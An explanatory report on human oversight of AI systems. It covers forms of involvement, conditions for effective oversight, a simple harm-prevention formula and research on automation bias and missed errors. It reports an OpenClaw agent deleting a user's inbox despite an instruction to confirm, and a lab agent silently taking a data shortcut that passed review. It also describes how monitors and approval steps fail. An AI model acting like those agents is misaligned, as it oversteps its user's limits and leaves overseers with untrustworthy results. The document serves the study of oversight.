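# Which Kinds of Human Involvement Amount to Oversight of an AI System

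## Five ways people take part in running an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring what the system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity aimed at reducing the risks of using the system for a particular task, and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Regulators ask for oversight and companies promise it, but the term covers very different kinds of work.

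When a company says that a human oversees its AI, that person could be doing one of several jobs. According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, the documentation for an agent product called Work, the user gets "delegation with supervision": the user can follow the agent's progress live and has to approve sensitive steps before they happen. Watching and approving are different jobs, because a user who looks away can miss what the agent does, while ignoring an approval request only delays the work. At another company, the human might steer a machine by remote control or check a sample of last week's decisions.

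Many of the newer arrangements concern AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment, such as a web browser or a company's file store. An agent chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, whereas a simple chatbot only produces an answer.

### The five forms

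In *teleoperation*, a person directly controls the system's movements or actions from another place. For example, someone in another city might steer a robotaxi around roadworks over a video link. The practice is much older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the best-known scale of automation, Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, to undersea teleoperation.

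An *approval gate* is a point at which the system must stop until a person says yes or no. An email agent has a gate at the sending step if it cannot send a drafted reply until the user presses a button. The same agent may have no gate at the reading step, so it can read the whole inbox without asking anyone.

In *exception handling*, the system works alone and passes to a person only the cases that it, or a rule, marks as difficult. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports a scenario from a 2025 research seminar in which one remote person is responsible for a fleet of self-driving vehicles but does not watch them continuously. The vehicles send critical situations to that person but make time-critical decisions themselves, so the person mostly makes planning decisions, such as choosing a route, or puts a vehicle into a safe state. When the person only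 advises and the vehicle keeps driving itself, this is usually called *remote assistance*. Waymo and Tesla both employ remote staff for their robotaxis, but an outsider cannot tell from the word "remote" alone whether such a person drives or advises.

In a *post-hoc audit*, a person examines decisions or actions after they have taken effect, either by sampling them or in response to a complaint or incident. Suppose an automated filter removes a post from a social network, the author appeals, and a moderator reads the post the next day. The moderator can restore it, but it has already been missing for a day.

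In *passive monitoring*, a system acts without asking while a person watches and may step in. For example, a developer lets a coding agent run commands and reads them as they scroll past, ready to press stop.

| Form | Who starts the contact | Does the system wait? | What the person sees | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The person, or a system that is stuck | Yes, it moves only on command | Live video and sensor readings, or a remote screen | This case, moment by moment |
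| Approval gate | The system | Yes, until a yes or no | The proposed action, often in summary | This case: allow it or block it |
| Exception handling | The system, or a rule that sorts cases | Usually, for the cases it passes on; the others go ahead | Only the cases marked as difficult | The cases passed on, and none of the others |
| Post-hoc audit | The auditor, or someone who complains | No | A record of what has already happened | Mostly later cases; sometimes this one, by reversing it |
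| Passive monitoring | The person | No | A live view, a dashboard or a running log | This case, if the person is quick enough |

The last column matters most to people affected by a decision. An audit that improves a hiring system may help next year's applicants a lot, but it does little for an applicant the system has already wrongly rejected. Gaube and colleagues build this difference into their framework by separating real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer noticing over many patients that the model's accuracy is drifting and having it retrained. They add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce regulations and contracts. A person who can change a case may also make it worse, as when a radiologist "corrects" a report that was right.

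Feng and colleagues classify agents differently, by the role that the user plays: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that a developer can choose the role separately from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. The names overlap only partly with the five forms. Their "operator" does most of the planning and calls on the agent for help, which need not involve remote control. Their "approver" signs off consequential actions but also helps when the agent is stuck, and so combines an approval gate with exception handling. Their "observer" can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The scheme does not include auditors, because it describes the user of an agent during a task, and an auditor is often somebody else who arrives later.

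### Gates and switches

The most common terms for human involvement are "in the loop" and "on the loop", but writers have long used them loosely, so a buyer who reads "human in the loop" in a brochure learns very little from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to give a model feedback to learn from. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the phrase for systems in which the AI drives the process and a person is involved only occasionally, and relabels systems in which a person makes the decisions as "AI-in-the-loop".

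Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to distinguish these roles by the person's causal contribution. A person is *in the loop* of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process produces its output by default, but they can intervene to prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A rough test is whether the work stops when the person is away. If it does, the person is in the loop; otherwise, they are at most on the loop.

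The difference can depend on a small design detail. Baum and Laux use two neighbouring levels from a later version of the ten-level scale as an example. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then goes ahead. The levels are only one step apart and might look almost the same on a screen, with a proposed action and a couple of buttons. But if the person is too tired or busy to respond, or is asleep, the computer will still act at level 6, whereas at level 5 it won't.

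For Baum and Laux, the role of someone who watches, finds nothing wrong and does nothing depends on the arrangement. If the output needs a signature to take effect, the signature is a gate, however routine it has become. If it does not, the watching made no difference to that particular output, but they still do not regard the watcher as idle, because the watcher would have intervened if the output had been faulty. The value of the arrangement then depends entirely on whether that intervention would have happened, which is hard to check from the outside when nothing goes wrong.

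Four of the five forms fit the scheme fairly easily. Approval gates put a person in the loop, as does teleoperation while it lasts. (A remote driver who takes over a self-driving car is on the loop until the takeover, and then in the loop because the car's next actions depend on the driver.) Passive monitoring and post-hoc audit put a person on the loop.

Exception handling is harder to classify. Across all cases, the person is not in the loop, since most cases go through without human involvement. For the difficult cases alone, the person is a gate if the system waits for an answer, and a switch if it acts on its own best guess after a while. Baum and Laux do not discuss exception handling as a type, but they do say that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of the decision process. This matters in practice because a company can truthfully say that a human decides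 every difficult case even when a machine decides which cases count as difficult.

Baum and Laux's conclusion that human oversight, properly speaking, is always an on-the-loop role is more open to dispute. They hold that an overseer stands outside the process and corrects it, while a person in the loop is one of its working parts. They seem right that somebody who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging any of them, is in the loop and oversees nothing. But an approver who reads a request, sees that it is harmful and refuses it has surely done what an overseer should do. Baum and Laux can accommodate this person because they allow one human to hold both roles, though they warn that the combination brings conflicts of interest and a loss of critical distance. Whether to call the careful approver an overseer or an operator who also oversees is largely a matter of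 wording. The useful part of their argument is the distinction between having a position in the causal chain and having the information, authority and readiness to use it.

### During, afterwards and beforehand

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop involvement into three kinds, according to when it happens. In *synchronous* involvement, a person monitors the system as it acts and can intervene immediately. In *asynchronous* involvement, a person goes through daily logs or a weekly audit afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future, for example by adjusting its settings or having it retrained. In *anticipatory* involvement, a person sets limits beforehand on what the system may do.

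Involvement counts as "during" rather than "afterwards" if the person can still intervene before the particular decision takes effect, however long ago the system made it. If an office collects a week of automated decisions and releases them only after a review on Friday, Baum and Laux class the review as synchronous with a delay. If nothing could leave the office without the reviewer's consent, the review would even be a gate under their rule about signatures. An organisation understates its oversight if it calls such a review an "audit", and may overstate it if it calls a check on already released decisions a "review step".

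A person who sets limits beforehand judges whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough, rather than whether a given decision was acceptable, as someone who monitors or audits does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the imagined example of a research group head who lets an agent sort her email, draft routine replies, arrange meetings and decline unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves each one, she has hardly delegated anything. If she only checks the general pattern occasionally, she may find out too late that the agent has told a journalist about unpublished work. So she writes down in advance what the agent may do, what it must keep confidential and which messages it must pass to her. Later she inspects what happened and revises the rules.

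Every programmer limits what a program will do, but Baum and Laux count setting limits as human involvement only if it concerns a system in operation and a specific setting, and if the person can look at the results and change the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit is part of the design. Revision matters because someone who wrote the rules once and never opened the logs has no more influence over today's emails than someone who left the company a year ago.

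Limits set beforehand also shape the five forms of involvement. The research leader's rules determine which messages reach her as exceptions, and a similar rule could require approval before every reply to a journalist.

### Several roles at once

One person can hold several of these positions towards the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving vehicle that changes lanes only when the human confirms, so the human is in the loop for lane changes. The vehicle picks its own route around traffic, but the human can override the choice and is therefore on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the vehicle brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to intervene. If the human can adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance of the brakes in advance, perhaps within a range fixed by law, this is anticipatory involvement. Without such a setting, the human has no influence on emergency braking.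 The claim that this car has a human in the loop is therefore true for lane changes but not for emergency braking, where a mistake is most likely to hurt someone.

Commercial agents mix the forms in much the same way, and often let the user change the mixture. Claude Code, a coding agent whose documentation Anthropic publishes, has a manual mode that stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In another mode, the agent edits files in its working folder freely and the developer reviews the changes afterwards. In a planning mode, the user normally approves the whole plan once before the agent carries it out. In "auto mode", now the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026),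 when the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to manual approvals. The user therefore handles exceptions instead of approving actions. Rules that the user wrote beforehand to forbid certain tools apply in every mode. A keystroke switches between several of the modes, so two colleagues with the same software may have quite different amounts of control over what it does.

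OpenAI's products show a similar blend. *ChatGPT agent* describes a product, since withdrawn, that asked for confirmation before high-impact actions, required the user to watch on certain websites and let the user take over its browser to log in. In a newer product, ChatGPT Work, the agent by default has to ask before it uses a website, and consequential actions need a separate confirmation. The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* had to take over the browser, which runs on a remote computer, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. The reviewer was briefly teleoperating the system, before the agent continued alone and fetched the data.

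## What must be true for human involvement to count as oversight

A person in the loop or on it has a chance to change what an AI system does, but often cannot use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the purpose of oversight as mainly the reduction of risk, and gives four conditions a person must meet to avert a harm reliably. The person needs causal power (an action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (knowledge that the harm is coming and which action would help), self-control (being in a fit state to act) and fitting intentions (wanting to act). Several later works adopt these conditions, including the seminar report by Langer and colleagues.

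### The four conditions

A person has *causal power* if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much they need depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a faulty ranking and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or raising objections in an office where everybody ignores them by default.

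In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, met every condition for oversight except being able to stop the system from where she was. She had told an AI agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and then watched it delete her inbox. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted, and she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that hundreds of emails were lost. Yue was alert, could see what was happening and badly wanted it to stop. But nothing forced the agent to wait for her answer, even though her instruction to confirm looked like an approval gate.

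*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to decide well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a Data & Society report, describes a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's rule was to average the speeds of each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the final figures fell within the permitted error. The team discovered the shortcut only because they went through the agent's steps. A reviewer who saw only the output file would have accepted the result, even if they were expert, attentive,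 conscientious and free to reject it.

A person has *self-control* here if they can decide on any of the actions open to them and then carry it out. Severe lack of sleep removes self-control, and a badly designed job can too. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, in a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. This person may have good displays, a working stop control and a sincere wish to protect the passengers, and still not be paying attention when they need to intervene. A person who acts on reflex still has self-control. If a worker slams the stop button milliseconds before a robot arm hits a coworker, Sterz and colleagues treat that as a real decision.

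*Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. The starkest example in Sterz and colleagues' paper is a racist who oversees an admissions system and overwrites its results when it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer has all the power, information and self-control the role requires, but not the right intentions. A more ordinary case is a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness in the software's ranking. If correcting the unfairness requires inviting people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict, and the manager may quietly drop one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but argues that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

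Competence is not on the list because it works through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to notice a problem, stay in control and choose the right way to intervene. The conditions can also be divided differently. In a later talk, summarised in the seminar report, Langer and Sterz name only three and group "control and power" together. All the conditions come in degrees, and a person counts as effective if they have enough of each for the setting. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. The lawyers at the seminar concluded that legal criteria alone cannot settle this, since any threshold involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

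### A second list of four

Passi and Singh also name four components of effective oversight for AI agents. The user must understand what the agent can do and how it tends to fail (knowledge), and see what it is doing in a particular run, including the steps between request and result (observation). The user must also be able to direct its work, for example by limiting its tools and data (control), and to pause, correct, undo or shut down its work in time (intervention).

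Epistemic access consists roughly of knowledge and observation, which are worth separating because a person can have one without the other. In the same laboratory, an agent might pass data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label then shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. A user may look at that graph and see nothing wrong unless they already know that agents make this kind of mistake.

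Causal power consists of control, exercised mostly before or during the work, and intervention, exercised mostly during or after it. Passi and Singh hold that intervention depends on the other three components, so a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the agent systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, and neglected the other components. One practical reason, they suggest, is that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

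Sterz and colleagues' conditions include self-control and fitting intentions, which have no counterpart among Passi and Singh's four components. Passi and Singh warn that reliable agents make people complacent, and they want employers to give overseers time, training and authority. But an exhausted user, or one whose pay depends on clearing requests quickly, fails only the intervention component, and nothing in the list accounts for the failure. The list is more useful to a builder deciding what to repair in a product, while Sterz and colleagues' conditions are more useful to someone judging a whole arrangement, including the overseer.

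### The conditions as a chain

Neither list tells a reader how much harm a particular arrangement prevents. For that, it helps to follow a harmful case through the steps at which a person could stop it. Three quantities are enough for a rough estimate:

- *q* is the share of harmful cases that reach the person before the harm is final.
- *d* is the chance that the person recognises such a case once it has reached them.
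- *a* is the chance that the person can and does act in time once they have recognised it.

The estimate is then their product:

**share of harm prevented = q × d × a**

This formula is this report's own simplification. Each term is measured only on the cases that passed the previous step, so the terms can be multiplied even if the steps are related. The product of the last two terms, d × a, is the *catch rate*, the share of harmful cases put before a person that the person recognises and stops.

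The four conditions affect different parts of the chain. Epistemic access mostly affects d, and causal power mostly affects a. Causal power also affects q, because a reviewer can't prevent damage that happened before the case arrived. Self-control and fitting intentions affect both d and a, since a tired or unwilling person may fail to look or to act. Gaube and colleagues divide the process into finer steps. For monitoring to succeed, the right information must be available to the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention to succeed, the overseer must be able and willing to act, and a suitable action must be feasible at that moment. Availability belongs partly to q and partly to d, because a case can reach a reviewer without the detail that would reveal the problem.

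People can also stop or change things that were right. Such false interventions do harm of their own, through delay, lost business or a worse decision, and the estimate has to subtract it:

**net benefit = (H × q × d × a) − (F × c)**

Here H is the number of harmful cases, F is the number of false interventions, and c is the average loss from a false intervention, as a fraction of the harm done by one harmful case.

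The formula treats all harmful cases as equally bad, so it overrates an arrangement that catches many trivial errors but misses the one disaster. It also leaves out two ways people can lower H by preventing harmful cases. They can set limits beforehand, and they can run audits, which can prevent such cases in later months. For the cases the auditor reads, q depends on how much of the harm can still be undone.

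Still, the terms direct attention to the right things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, similarly recommends that evaluations measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, rather than just whether an approval button is present. Measuring the terms takes some care, and one method is to place known errors, called seeded errors, among real cases.

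### A worked example

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** An AI agent decides 10,000 refund requests a month for an online shop. If nobody intervenes, it pays out 100 fraudulent ones, and the shop can't recover the money. The shop is choosing between two ways to involve a clerk.

Under the approval gate, the clerk must approve every refund before it is paid, so every fraudulent request reaches the clerk in time and q is 1. But the clerk has 10,000 requests to review, only 100 of them fraudulent, and recognises one fraud in five. Under the exception queue, a rule sends the clerk 400 requests that look unusual, including 25 of the 100 frauds, and the agent pays the others without asking. The clerk has time to look into each of the 400 and recognises four in five of the frauds among them. In both arrangements, the clerk blocks 90% of the frauds they recognise and lets the rest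 through because a customer is complaining or the day's work has to be finished.

| | Approval gate | Exception queue |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the clerk sees | 10,000 | 400 |
| q (frauds that reach the clerk in time) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| d (frauds the clerk recognises) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| a (recognised frauds the clerk blocks) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of harm prevented | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Frauds stopped, out of 100 | 18 | 18 |
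| Honest requests wrongly blocked | 99 | 15 |
| Net benefit, if a wrong block costs a tenth of a fraud | 8.1 | 16.5 |

The gate and the queue each let 82 of the 100 frauds through. Yet the shop could truthfully advertise that a human approves every refund if it used the gate, or that a specialist investigates every suspicious refund if it used the queue.

The product can never be larger than its smallest term. With q at 0.25, a clerk who recognised and blocked every fraud in the queue would stop only 25. If the shop trains its clerk until d reaches 1, the number of frauds stopped rises from 18 to 22.5. If it instead improves the sorting rule so that half of the frauds reach the clerk, the number doubles from 18 to 36. At the gate, the same effort should go into d, because even a clerk who blocked every recognised fraud would stop only 20. An organisation should therefore find out which term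 is lowest before spending money on a faster stop button or a better-qualified reviewer.

A broader sorting rule raises q but may lower d, because it gives the clerk more to read. If the rule sent all 10,000 requests to the clerk, the queue would become the gate.

### Influence and improvement

A person has *influence* if outcomes would have been different without them. They bring *improvement* if their involvement makes outcomes better on balance. Influence is necessary but not sufficient for improvement within the cases at hand.

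In the refund example, the clerk at the gate changes 117 outcomes a month by blocking 18 frauds and 99 honest requests, while the clerk at the queue changes only 33. Counting overrides as a sign of active oversight would favor the gate, even though about 85% of the clerk's interventions there are mistakes. If a wrong block costs the shop a fifth as much as a fraud instead of a tenth, because angry customers leave, the gate's net benefit falls to −1.8. The shop would be slightly better off with no clerk, even before paying wages. The queue would still have a net benefit of 15.

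Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on automated outputs and missed errors, and other research in which people trusted the system too little and overrode accurate or fair outputs. They add that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed. Giving people the final decision doesn't guarantee good oversight either. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen in which people formally made the decisions, but seeing an algorithm's risk scores changed those decisions and in some cases made them worse or less fair.

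A person with less influence over a decision can sometimes improve it more. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software proposes a small set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses. On certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the proposed set.

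Whether a person improves matters also depends on what the result is compared with. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards. Handover requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, ideally so well that person and system together do better than either alone. The formula above compares the arrangement with the system alone. An arrangement that passes that test may still do worse than a skilled person working without the system, so an organisation that replaced such people with software should make that comparison too.

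### Legitimacy and accountability

The chain measures only prevented harm, but people also want human involvement for other reasons. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists trustworthiness, human autonomy and accountability among the aims of oversight, alongside reducing risk. Authorising consequential actions, the role that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces to the weapons debate, can matter even if it doesn't change the outcome. A prisoner may reasonably insist that a human, not a program, decide on parole, even if both would reach the same decision. On this view, an arrangement with a low q × d × a could still be worth having.

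The objection is sound, and Sterz and colleagues say that they set these other aims aside, but accountability needs many of the same conditions. On their definition, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control over it. An effective overseer is then a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. If a company names an overseer who has no time to read and no power to stop anything, it has decided who will be blamed without making anyone responsible in this sense. Passi and Singh call such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. People in the role may sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the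 crash than participants who had one.

Baum and colleagues offer a version of accountability that requires less control over each case. They distinguish being answerable, which means owing others an explanation and justification, from being blameworthy. Their research group head, for example, wrote rules for her email agent. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, she has no chance to stop that message, and q is zero for that case. She still has to answer for whether her rules protected what her position required her to protect, and whether she checked and revised them often enough for the risks involved. Writing rules and keeping logs only as a formality does not meet this duty, and Baum and colleagues call it "oversight theatre". They also want people affected by the agent to be able to challenge what it did, which requires recognised standing and the resources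 to use it. The formula includes neither the duty to answer for the rules nor the ability of affected people to challenge the agent's actions.

So an organisation may have good reason to keep a human role that stops little harm, and the law may require one. But it should then state the role's purpose and check that the conditions for it are met, such as having a person who can explain the decision and a way for others to contest it. It should not also count the role as a safeguard against harm. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who feel accountable may pay closer attention, which would raise d. But accountability can also conflict with preventing harm. If overseers must file a report each time they override the system and fear that they cannot justify doing so, they may let a bad output stand, which lowers a.

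## Why people miss errors in systems that usually work

An overseer who has the time, authority and will to stop a harmful action must still notice it. Psychologists have studied this step, the *d* in the formula q × d × a, since the 1940s, mostly with pilots, plant operators and students at simulators. They have found that skill and goodwill help less than one might expect, and that a person's chance of noticing an error depends heavily on how often errors occur and what else the person has to do at the time.

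### The clock test

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He sat volunteers in front of a blank dial on which a pointer moved round in regular steps. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to respond. Anyone paying attention could see the double jumps, yet the volunteers missed more of them after the first half hour than during it. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

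The volunteers in the clock test got worse because they had to keep watching something on which almost nothing happened. Trust in automation cannot explain the result, since none of them was supervising a machine that made decisions.

### Bainbridge's ironies

By the early 1980s, automation had turned many plant operators into similar watchers. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining jobs are mostly to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both harder.

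Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That claim is stronger than Mackworth's clock test supports, since the volunteers still caught most of the jumps. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

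Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot follow its working in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asked how a person can know which decisions to accept if human judgement was not good enough to make them. This objection has less force where people and software fail in different ways, because someone who is worse than the software on average may still catch its mistakes.

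Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who has only watched for months may control the plant like a beginner, overcorrecting until the process swings back and forth. The operator also lacks a sense of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but someone who must act within seconds has no time to do that. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience, so the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training.

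Later researchers grouped these problems under the name *out-of-the-loop performance*. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, repeats Kaber and Endsley's 1997 list: operators fail to notice changes and intervene, trust the computer too much, lose track of the system's state and lose their manual skill. "The loop" here means what a person knows and can still do. Someone whose signature a process requires is in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, but may lack the knowledge or skill to be in the loop in this sense.

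Missing errors does not make people the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, criticises human factors specialists for treating variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control. People adapt when a procedure or display does not fit the situation, and few of the specialists' solutions would work if they didn't.

### Automation complacency

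Bainbridge reasoned from industrial plants and cockpits, and a decade later *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation badly when its reliability stays constant. In four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

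After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the failures when they looked, but they seem to have looked less when they also had to manage steering and fuel. This is *automation complacency*, in which people check an automated system less because it has usually worked, and so miss its failures.

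Aviation incident reports provide similar evidence. According to Gawron, Jones and Endsley reviewed 143 incidents from a US reporting system and found that failure to monitor was a major problem, most often because another task had distracted the pilot. Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 that crashed near Miami in 1972. The crew were busy with a landing-gear indicator light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending.

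### Automation bias

The routine in the 1993 experiment handled a task in the background, but many AI systems tell a person what to do. This adds another source of error, *automation bias*, which means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It leads to *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows a wrong instruction despite information that contradicts it.

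Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the standard experiment on both errors in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

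| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | no instructions given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, because the aid helped with the 88 events it handled correctly. Whether the aid is worth using depends on which events it fails to flag, since five extra correct responses in a hundred would not make up for a missed engine fire.

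Excessive trust does not adequately explain why people miss errors. The students thought that the aid alerted them to about 81% of events, but it actually alerted them to 94%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, likewise notes that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is. Many users therefore already believe that the AI makes mistakes, and they may still not check its work after being warned.

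### Practice, training and a second person

In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether training or a second person would reduce these errors. They compared two-person crews with people working alone, and varied the instructions participants received. Training specifically about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong instructions from the system) but not omission errors (missing events). One likely reason is that a trained person can check an instruction from the system, but has no cue to check anything when the system gives none. Crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals did.

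In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. They wrote that automation bias also affects both groups and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The crew experiment suggests that training or instructions may help slightly, at least with commission errors.

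In their model, complacency and automation bias overlap, and attention is central to both. Both depend on the combination of the person, the situation and the automation. Some people are more prone to them than others. Gawron reports an experiment in which students who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring. A heavy workload gives such a person a reason to look elsewhere, and a system that performs consistently makes this seem safe. As long as errors remain rare, most skipped checks do no harm, so experience rarely prompts the person to resume checking.

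Changing the work itself is a better-supported remedy. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, researchers have a good understanding from experiments of how returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. For an AI system, that might mean having the reviewer decide some cases without seeing the system's answer.

### Rare targets

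People also miss rare things when no automation is involved. Radiologists were the first to worry that they might overlook tumours because so few scans contain one. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the idea in a visual search experiment and found that people missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, reported an illustration that Wolfe based on laboratory results. If 20 X-rays of bags with weapons are mixed with 20 of harmless bags, a typical searcher misses about four weapons. When the same 20 are in a pile of 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine, although the weapons are no better hidden. The *base rate*, the share of cases that are in fact harmful or wrong, has fallen from 50% to 2%, and the searcher catches a smaller share of the weapons. By the same effect, reviewers would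 catch a larger share of the fraud in the invented refund clerk's exception queue, where about 6% of requests are fraudulent, than at the approval gate, where 1% are.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments such as the clock test soon disappear, whereas a screener's image stays until the screener moves on. An AI agent's commands scrolling up a screen resemble the signals in the clock test, and an approval request that waits for an answer resembles the screener's image. The low-prevalence effect shows that people can miss rare targets even when the evidence stays in view.

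*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and others in which drivers noticed fewer hazards when hazards became rare. Some kinds of target can also be much rarer than the overall rate suggests. In a baggage-screening game, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches an AI system's common mistakes may therefore be poor at catching unusual ones.

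Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In one laboratory study, searchers who had a chance to correct their last answer could catch their own mistakes, so they had apparently seen the target but responded too fast. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the misses to drifting attention. In that study, 60 people searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, while the researchers recorded how often their minds wandered. Letting people correct their last answer would help if they had responded too fast, but would do little if their attention had drifted.

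The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Detection increased only when the researchers inserted short bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people how they had done. This also produced more false alarms, which in an oversight role means more unnecessary interventions.

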